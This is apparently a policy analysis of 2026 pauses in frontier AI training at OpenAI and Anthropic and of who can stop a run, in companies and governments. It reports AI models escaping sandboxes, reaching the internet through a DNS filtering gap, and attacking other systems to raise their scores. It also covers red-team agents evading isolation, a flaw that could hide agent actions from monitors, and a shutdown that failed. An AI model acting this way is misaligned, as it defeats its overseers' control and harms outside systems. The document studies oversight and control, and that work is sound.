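|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, disclosed 20 July | Unwanted actions in internal use | Employees' access | Work on the model and its safeguards | Not given; ended some weeks before 20 July | Safeguards tested on replays of past failures | OpenAI |
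| OpenAI's RL pause, disclosed 18 August | Hugging Face incident; signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | RL on the latest models intended for release | Other research; customer products | Two weeks | Hardened research systems; wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | The same | That run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August | New security rules in place; more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
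| OpenAI's September pause | Internal model reached the internet | RL, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Red-teaming of research systems | 11 days, to 1 October | Flaws repaired; better monitoring and shutdown | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's summer pause, disclosed 31 August | Unauthorised actions in cyber tests | Higher-risk RL environments; some cyber evaluations | Lower-risk RL | Several weeks; partly still in force on 31 August | Real-time monitoring; manual review of some environments | Anthropic |
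| Anthropic's pre-training delay, disclosed 30 November | No incident | Pre-training of the next model | Work other than that pre-training | From November to January at the earliest | A date; safety and security work | Anthropic |

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face incident was broader than the two-week pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, and fairly soon restored a limited way of running code. According to Fortune (2026), other research and work on customer products continued while RL on its latest models was paused. OpenAI gave safety and alignment jobs priority in the move to new, more secure environments.

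The date of the September incident is slightly uncertain. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, puts it on 2 September, but Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October. The table omits OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra because that was a product decision. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused.

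Anthropic's summer pause followed two sets of incidents. On 30 July the company reported three cases of unauthorised access, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal a pause in training. The company told Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

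By 31 August Anthropic had resumed most of its RL under a new classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape the environment. Some high-risk environments were still paused, pending human review or a better version of the classifier. This is a good way to restart, since the most dangerous tasks don't hold up harmless ones. But Anthropic resumed while it was still investigating the incidents and before METR had begun a planned independent review, so it was relying more on containment and monitoring than on a settled explanation.

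Anthropic tested a plausible partial explanation by deliberately training a model on 80 real RL environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to get a better score. The version from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. Reviewing environments before they return to training therefore addresses a real cause, though Anthropic says it is not the only one. Anthropic later admitted that its tests before release had also failed to reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that recreates the conditions of the failure by giving the model a faulty hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

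Anthropic set the strictest restart rule of the year in an episode that attracted much less attention. By the spring, it was creating RL environments faster than it could check them, and it had found that some runs were accidentally training on models' chains of thought. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Each of these had to be repaired before it was reinstated, and had to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run. That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job.

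### Did OpenAI's August conditions address what failed in September?

OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, and the next escape came 23 days later. Exame describes the model involved only as an internal one in training, so it may or may not have belonged to the restarted run. The model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, and it used a gap in the network's DNS filtering to question an outside chatbot. It didn't work out who the person was and asked for more information.

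| What OpenAI required in August | What happened in September |
|---|---|
| An alert within 30 minutes | The alert came within 15 minutes |
| Responders pause the activity if they cannot clear a critical alert within 30 minutes | The run stopped about two and a half hours after human review began |
| One compromised job or service does not by itself open the internet | One configuration error did |
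| Stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training | The model went outside its authorised task |

Detection had improved enormously since July, so on that point the August conditions worked.

The isolation rule targeted the right weakness but didn't achieve its purpose. The fault was a configuration error rather than the compromised job or service that OpenAI had in mind in August, but it was still enough on its own to let the model out. After the incident, OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. OpenAI had seemed to promise independent layers like these in its August rule.

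The slow stop is the more worrying failure. OpenAI's investigation found that an automatic shutdown staff had expected did not happen, which caused confusion. If the alert was in the critical category, the stop took about five times as long as the procedure allowed. The people reviewing the alert may well have thought the software had already halted the run. A drill with a planted escape could have exposed the problem before 28 August if staff had timed how long the computation took to stop. A drill that tests only the alarm does not show whether the shutdown works.

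The August measures also focused on preventing a repeat of July. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. For one of the main alignment tests, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and set up decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when it got stuck. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The difference is impressive, but it concerns one model on hacking tasks. The September model was doing something closer to ordinary web research, and a hacking test would be unlikely to show what it might do there.

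The August conditions covered most of what later went wrong, but OpenAI had not confirmed that all of them would work. They still made a difference. The September episode ended within hours and did no reported damage, whereas the July one lasted for days and reached several other organisations.

### The evidence behind the October restart

OpenAI prepared more thoroughly for its restart on 1 October. It had teams of agents attack its research systems, and researchers gave the agents source code and hints, which made the test harder on the systems than if the agents had started with nothing. According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI then patched the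 software, tightened the network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune, the tests found no route to the internet that was both trivial for agents to use and hidden from the company's monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that set off an alarm. The claim therefore depends heavily on the monitors and on the stop working, and the stop did not work in September.

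Finding a lot of flaws is reassuring only if few remain. Two teams can estimate how many remain by searching separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 30. Between them the teams found 25, so about five remain. If only three flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 still to find. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Real flaws vary, so the true number remaining is probably larger. A small overlap would be a good reason to postpone a restart.

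On 22 October, three weeks after the runs restarted, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities they had found at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

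The red-teaming also turned up a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its maintainers had fixed the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Other developers may well have had the same flaw in their research systems. A search for the same fault in other runs should therefore extend to other companies, which OpenAI's report to the maintainers made possible.

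The most valuable change may be OpenAI's decision to have frontier models use web pages it has stored offline, instead of the live internet, during training. This removes part of the hazard instead of guarding against it, because a model that can learn from stored pages has less need for an open connection. But OpenAI's systems are not physically isolated, because they keep the connections they need to operate.

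### What Anthropic's delay achieves

Anthropic's postponement of its next pre-training run is the only case in the table that didn't follow a failure or a worrying test result. Lotz reports that Amodei called it proactive and said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. Anthropic wants the time for safety and security work. This may well be the delay its share prospectus mentioned as a guard against weight theft.

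If so, the timing is right, since there are no new weights to steal yet. The delay is also less disruptive than an interruption would be, because no run is left half-finished and the chips can do other work.

A pause before a training run delays the next model by less than the length of the pause. Suppose a 90-day run started 60 days late, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After 60 days, the same model would need about a sixth less computation, so the run would take 75 days and finish 45 days later than planned. If the developer also had a fifth more chips by then, the run would finish about 33 days late. Two months of security work is worth a delay of five or six weeks to the developer, and probably to everyone else.

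The delay does less to slow the growth of AI capabilities in general. As Lotz describes it, the delay covers the pre-training of one model, so Anthropic can continue RL on its existing models. The hypothetical run's 100,000 chips, freed for 60 days, could carry out 30 runs the size of Run B. If a developer used them that way, its models might have more dangerous abilities at the end of the delay than at the start. If it used them to test safeguards or serve customers, the delay would have provided real extra time. The effect therefore depends on how the developer uses the chips during the delay, which a start date doesn't specify.

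As of 30 November, January was still only the earliest date for the run. For outsiders to judge whether it was ready, Anthropic would have to say beforehand what must be true when the run begins, for example that an outside team had tried and failed to steal a dummy set of weights.

### Restraint, or repairs after failures

An optimist can point out that two competing companies stopped valuable work within weeks of each other, though no law required it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI also held back parts of Astra's training, even though the model had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, but they restarted without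 visible commercial disaster, which makes it harder to argue that stopping is impossible in practice.

A sceptic can reply that the pauses were short, that the companies judged their own readiness, and that most of the pauses followed failures. The first criticism is the weakest. OpenAI paused RL on its newest models for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July, when it discovered its agents' role in the attack, and 1 October, when it restarted. That is about a third of the time, which is a lot for a company in a race. The length of a pause also matters less than whether the repairs were complete when it ended, and they were not complete when the August pause ended.

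The other two criticisms are stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to stop, what counted as fixed and when to resume. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice this and act on it. A pause after a public embarrassment is poor evidence on that point, because continuing as if nothing had happened would also have hurt the company. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, since nobody was demanding it that week, but Anthropic could delay more easily than most companies. In September thezvi had argued that it was far enough ahead at the top end to hold back its largest models for a while.

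The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes its RL must go ahead and tries to minimize incidents, when it should run RL only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. No developer can literally guarantee that, but his objection is still useful for restarts because it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to continue. By that standard, OpenAI should have had to show on 28 August that its stop worked, and the September incident suggests that it could not have.

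The public record is also selective. Outsiders know about the pauses because the companies announced them, usually weeks later, but have little way to count the times staff saw a warning and let the work continue, as OpenAI's on-call team did in June. A record mostly of pauses will make developers look more cautious than they were.

Outsiders cannot confirm that a paused run stopped, that a delayed run would have started on the stated date, or that the repairs were finished before the restart. They also don't know who signed the approvals. Electricity use would not show whether a run stopped, because the cluster can draw just as much power on another job. Competitors are uncertain too. OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and it says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that suspects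 its rivals of only claiming to pause has less reason to pause for long itself.

An evaluator with access could answer most of these questions from existing records. A cluster's scheduler logs which job ran on which chips and when, so the log would show whether a run had stopped and what had replaced it. Outside evaluators already work with both companies but have less access than employees, which thezvi blames partly on trade secrets.

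## Who inside a company can stop a run

When a company decides for itself whether to stop a run, the decision may fall to an engineer on a night shift, the chief executive or a board committee. These people know different things and have different reasons to hesitate.

### Six possible holders

Ideally, the person with stop-work authority would understand the run, act within minutes, gain nothing from letting it continue and be hard to punish, but nobody at an AI company meets all four criteria.

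| Holder | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Detailed but patchy | Minutes, with access to the switch | Low; has a manager and usually shares | Weak |
| On-call engineer | Good on the alert, thin on its wider meaning | Minutes | Low | Weak, unless the procedure requires the stop |
| Safety officer | Good | Minutes to hours | Medium; executives appoint the officer | Medium |
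| Chief executive | Second-hand | Hours | Low; answers for revenue and launch dates | Strong |
| Board committee | Whatever managers report | Days or weeks | Fairly high | Strong |
| Embedded evaluator | Good within an agreed scope | Days or weeks | Medium; needs the company's permission to be there | Has another employer, but can lose access |

The people who can stop a run quickly are easy to fire, while board members have more job security but learn of problems late. In September, according to Business Today, a person was reviewing OpenAI's alert within minutes. A board committee would still have been scheduling a meeting. The committee is useful for slower questions, such as whether a model still falls within its permit, because it is removed from the launch schedule. A company therefore needs to divide the authority to stop a run among several people or groups, giving each the decisions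 that suit how quickly it can act.

Software can stop a run faster than a person can. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems now halt a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Automatic stops also help protect engineers from retaliation, since no manager can blame them for a stop that the software made. But the software can only respond to events that somebody foresaw.

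### OpenAI: an advisory group and a board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, so its members advise the people who decide whether to reappoint them. The framework also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, even though it may need to recommend stopping a run.

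The Safety and Security Committee is more independent. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can then reverse a decision or order a different course, which amounts to a veto.

It is less clear whether that veto covers training. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It also wrote that they had reviewed the safety assessment for its o1 model. OpenAI (2025) again described the committee as overseeing "major model releases". OpenAI's October 2025 understandings with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also concern halting a release.

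The committee has explicit authority over releases, but its authority over training is inferred from the framework's general wording. The board may reverse "a decision", and at the Critical level the framework requires adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI gave Astra that rating in September 2026, so the board should be able to reverse a decision to continue training it. In its November account of the three stages, OpenAI also wrote that the committee oversees its determinations, which include research. Below Critical, though, there may be no formal decision about training to reverse.

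Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so the rules may already have changed. OpenAI could settle the question by adding one sentence that gives the committee the power to halt any training run.

### Anthropic: a named officer and a dropped pledge

Anthropic gives the job to a named person, the responsible scaling officer. Under the 2025 versions of its responsible scaling policy, the officer approved training and deployment decisions that depended on safety assessments. The officer and the chief executive made the final decision together, and had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead with a deployment. Since the officer and the chief executive both had to agree, either could presumably have blocked a deployment. The officer's independence is limited,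 however, because Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They can appoint a majority of its directors, but under the scaling policy they only received information and gave advice. They could replace a board that ignored a danger, but that might take months. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

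In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Its February 2026 policy dropped that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Kaplan explained the change by saying that stopping while others raced ahead would help nobody.

His argument has some force, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the change weakens anyone inside Anthropic who wants to stop. Under the old policy, an officer had to show only that the safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, the officer also has to show that Anthropic is well ahead, which requires information that other companies keep secret. Written rules are useful to workers in dangerous industries because they spare them such arguments.

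OpenAI has a competitive exception too. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than a judgement about who is ahead, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

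Anthropic stopped a good deal of work after dropping its pledge, through the April freeze, the summer pause and the delay to the pre-training run, so a company evidently doesn't need a pledge to stop. But all three stops depended on executives who wanted them, and a pledge matters most when executives don't want to stop.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on committees of senior staff. The February 2025 version of its framework named three: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. When a model reaches an alert threshold, one or more of them reviews and approves the response plan. A model that has reached a critical capability level goes on general release only after the appropriate council judges its safety case adequate. The councils can therefore block a general release, but the framework gives them no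 explicit right to halt a run, and their members work for the company whose product they are judging.

| Body | Power | Advice or veto | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards and next steps | Advice | Yes, as advice |
| OpenAI's board and its committee | Review and reverse decisions | Veto | Explicit for release, implied for training |
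| Senior leaders under OpenAI's RL guidelines | Each can refuse a run | Veto | Yes, for RL |
| Anthropic's officer and chief executive (2025 policy) | Decide jointly | Probably a veto for each | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives decisions; appoints directors | Advice | Only through the board |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Approve response plans and safety cases | Veto at release | Not explicitly |

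None of these arrangements gives an ordinary employee a general right to halt a run. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendations and report suspected violations of the framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report violations anonymously and promised them protection from retaliation. At both companies, a run can continue while someone reviews the report.

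### Why the company stops too late

By the break-even rule, a one-day stop that costs $4.8 million is worth making if it has at least a 1 in 2,100 chance of preventing a $10 billion harm, counting everyone's losses. If the company would bear only $1 billion of those losses and outsiders the rest, the break-even probability for the company is ten times higher, about 1 in 210.

| Length of stop | Cost | Break-even for everyone | Break-even for the company |
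|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $4.8 million | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 |
| Two weeks | $67 million | 1 in 150 | 1 in 15 |

If the real chance is 1 in 1,000, a one-day stop costs $4.8 million and prevents an expected $10 million of harm. The company would bear only $1 million of that harm, so its accountants would advise it to continue, even if they acted in good faith and calculated correctly.

The incentive is even weaker for an individual. Spread evenly over eight billion people, a $10 billion harm costs each person $1.25. If the run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that harm, an engineer's expected share is about a tenth of a cent. An engineer with $2 million in unvested shares who sees a 1% chance of being fired for stopping the run expects to lose $20,000. Engineers sometimes act anyway because they care about other people, but a company shouldn't penalize them for it.

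### Reputation, liability and staff pressure

One reply is that the company would also lose its customers' trust after a serious accident. If that trust were worth another $2 billion, the company would bear $3 billion, and its break-even probability for a one-day stop would fall to about 1 in 625. But its reputation suffers only if outsiders find out. If there is an even chance that the accident stays secret, the break-even is about 1 in 420, which is still five times too high. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. OpenAI paused major work after the Hugging Face break-in became public, but it had let an evaluation continue in June, when nobody outside the company knew about the warning signs.

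Liability could close more of the gap by making the company pay for harm to strangers. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay for at most a tenth of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe, however strict the law. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage staff from writing down their doubts. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation, because he thinks neither is enough alone. thezvi agrees, because he thinks liability creates misaligned incentives.

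Staff pressure is the hardest of the three to judge. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a company that frightens them may lose them. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, was one of 1,386 people who signed a letter asking the US government to pace AI development. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports her guess that the signers were 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. That is a lot of people, but they appealed to the government, which suggests limited faith in their power at work.

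Employees can also resist a board's intervention. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Many of those employees owned shares they expected to sell soon. The episode showed that a board may struggle to use its strongest formal power, dismissing the chief executive, when most of the workforce objects.

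### Retaliation and whistleblower law

OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, around the start of October 2026. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers called this a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

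Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not said exactly what the three did. This uncertainty is itself harmful, because employees who don't know what is prohibited will avoid anything close to it, and may avoid outside evaluators altogether. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next, without being told why. The three addressed their letter of protest to the Safety and Security Committee, the body best placed to find out who is right.

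California's frontier AI law forbids developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

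However, it protects only people who report a danger, not people who halt a run. Outside evaluators such as METR are also not among the listed recipients. A company could use its employment contracts to fill both gaps. It could promise that no one will lose their job or unvested shares for stopping a run in good faith, and let an outside arbitrator decide disputes about good faith. These terms would remove most of the $20,000 expected loss for the engineer with $2 million in shares.

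### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving outside evaluators continuing access close to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models and training processes, but none of these duties would let them stop a run.

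Access so far has been much narrower. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident initially had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to delegate heavily to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

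Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which matter most for decisions about training. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

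Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay and a similar right to explain its limits publicly. But if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes another researcher complaining that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

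thezvi identifies a larger omission, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That was the first task on Amodei's list, and for stop decisions it is the most valuable one, because it would include confirming that a paused run had really stopped.

Transluce has one indirect way to get a run stopped. It can take a dispute over its conditions to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. If those findings were alarming, the board could act on them. This could work for a danger that develops over months, but the evaluators could not stop a run themselves in an emergency, such as an agent escaping.

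Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the comparison with banks fails because bank supervisors are there by law and a bank cannot send them away. He also expects badly paid evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the company they evaluate. Unpaid assessments and the cooling-off periods listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* partly answer the second point, but the first still stands. An evaluator who can lose access by annoying the company is poorly placed to make it idle its largest cluster. A contract could fix this for a single run by letting the evaluator order a stop and barring the company from ending the engagement until the run is over.

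### The White House accord and the planned standards body

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on dates in December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

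These steps could help if the auditors and committees get good information. But none of the announced milestones gives anyone the power to halt a run, including a committee that meets once to review compliance. The accord would be stronger if the minimum standards specified who at each company may stop a run and who must approve its restart.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business because the law requires them to belong to it. The AI companies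 intend to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), so their body would at first lack the legal backing that makes FINRA effective.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an AI safety organization whose functions would include supporting tests before deployment, setting rules for reporting incidents and accrediting auditors, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself, and they did not expect to include Meta in the first round. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

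TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes an earlier plan by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, for laboratories to submit models up to 30 days before release. The hypothetical 90-day run would be over by then. A standards body could have more effect on training by requiring every member to adopt the same internal stop rules and sending auditors to test them. That would also ease Kaplan's worry about stopping alone, since rivals would have to stop under the same conditions.

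### Many may stop, few may restart

A company can address several of these problems by letting anyone working on a run stop it, but allowing only a few people, acting together, to restart it.

| Time since the stop | Who can end it |
|---|---|
| First 30 minutes | Nobody; staff investigate |
| 30 minutes to 24 hours | Duty engineer and safety officer together |
| After 24 hours | Head of safety, a research leader with no stake in the run's schedule, and an outside evaluator, all three |
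| After 14 days without agreement | Board committee, after reading each person's written reasons |

If five people notice a warning sign and each independently has a 30% chance of stopping the run, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will. A single safety officer would have to be very brave and very well informed to be as likely to stop it.

Suppose each of the three signatories for a restart has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a bad repair. The chance that all three do so is 0.8% if their mistakes are unrelated, but it could be close to 20% if they share a deadline and a bonus scheme, so one signatory should come from outside. Requiring all three signatures can also delay a restart after a good repair. If each signatory wrongly rejects a good repair 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will do so in 27% of cases, so anyone who refuses should have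 to say what evidence would change their mind.

Letting staff stop a run may lead to needless stops. Suppose 200 people work on the hypothetical run and together make 25 needless stops in 90 days. If 20 last half an hour and five last a whole day, the short stops cost $2 million in total and the long ones $24 million, which together is about 6% of the run's $430 million chip bill. Because the long stops account for most of the cost, the company would save more by investigating quickly than by discouraging people from stopping the run. At $26 million, the rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm by about 1 in 385. A company that bears only a tenth of the harm would need a reduction of about 1 in 38 to justify the cost, and may therefore never adopt the rule unless somebody requires it.

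Sabotage is a more serious worry. A resentful employee, or an intruder with a stolen password, could stop a run repeatedly. Stopping a run should therefore require a physical security key, which an AI agent cannot copy from a server, and leave a record of who used it. Anyone who makes a groundless stop could need a colleague's agreement to make another that week. A stop should also pause the run without deleting anything or switching off the monitors. A saboteur could still waste some money, but anyone with enough access to stop a run could probably already do more damage to it in other ways.

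When everyone has the right to stop a run, several people may see the same alert and each assume that someone else is dealing with it. The duty engineer should therefore be required to decide whether to stop the run, and everyone else should keep the right to stop it. Whoever lets a run continue after a warning should also sign for that decision, so that the board can see how often this happens.

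Finally, employees need to practise stopping a run. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave safety drills a lower priority and put more effort into red-teaming its safeguards. Red-teaming can show whether a safeguard holds, but it doesn't teach a new engineer how to stop a run in the middle of the night, or show whether her manager would support her for doing so. A company could test both by asking a randomly chosen employee to stop a real run, without warning the managers, and timing how long it took.

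## What governments can block or halt

A company that bears only a tenth of the harm from its accidents has little reason to adopt a strict stop rule, so a government may have to impose one. It could require approval before a training run starts, order a halt in an emergency, or block the release of the finished model. A government that can block a model's release may still have no way to stop the training run that produces it. Europe and the United States were both in roughly this position in December 2026.

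### What the law allowed in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to governing training. A developer that intends to offer a general-purpose model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will cross it. In its guidelines, the Commission asks developers to estimate total compute before a large pre-training run begins, so it could learn about the hypothetical 90-day run before it started. But the developer does not have to wait for a response before training.

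The Commission's strongest power comes later, when it can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could keep the hypothetical model off the European market but could not halt its training.

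The European Commission's AI Office may learn of trouble early. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the office as well as to the public. But if the model responsible were still in training, the office would have to rely on persuasion.

American state laws mostly require AI developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can block a training run or a release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model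 that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws. The bill would take over their main subjects, which are disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Officials can learn a great deal from all three laws without gaining any power to stop a run.

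Federal review before release is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 created a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities and a group of "trusted partners" eligible for early access, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows Exploring Public*. A developer could still release a model that assessors judged dangerous. The September accord with the White House is also voluntary.

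China regulates release more strictly. Since 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. These rules also exempt development that stays inside the company.

| Law | Approval before training | Halt during training | Block or withdraw a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No; notice only | No | Yes, within the EU |
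| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No; disclosure, audits and reports |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | No; voluntary assessment |
| US export controls | No | Only indirectly, through foreign staff | Yes, as used in June 2026 |

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The last row of the table rests on a single case. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that, by the company's account, ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the practical effect a global kill switch.

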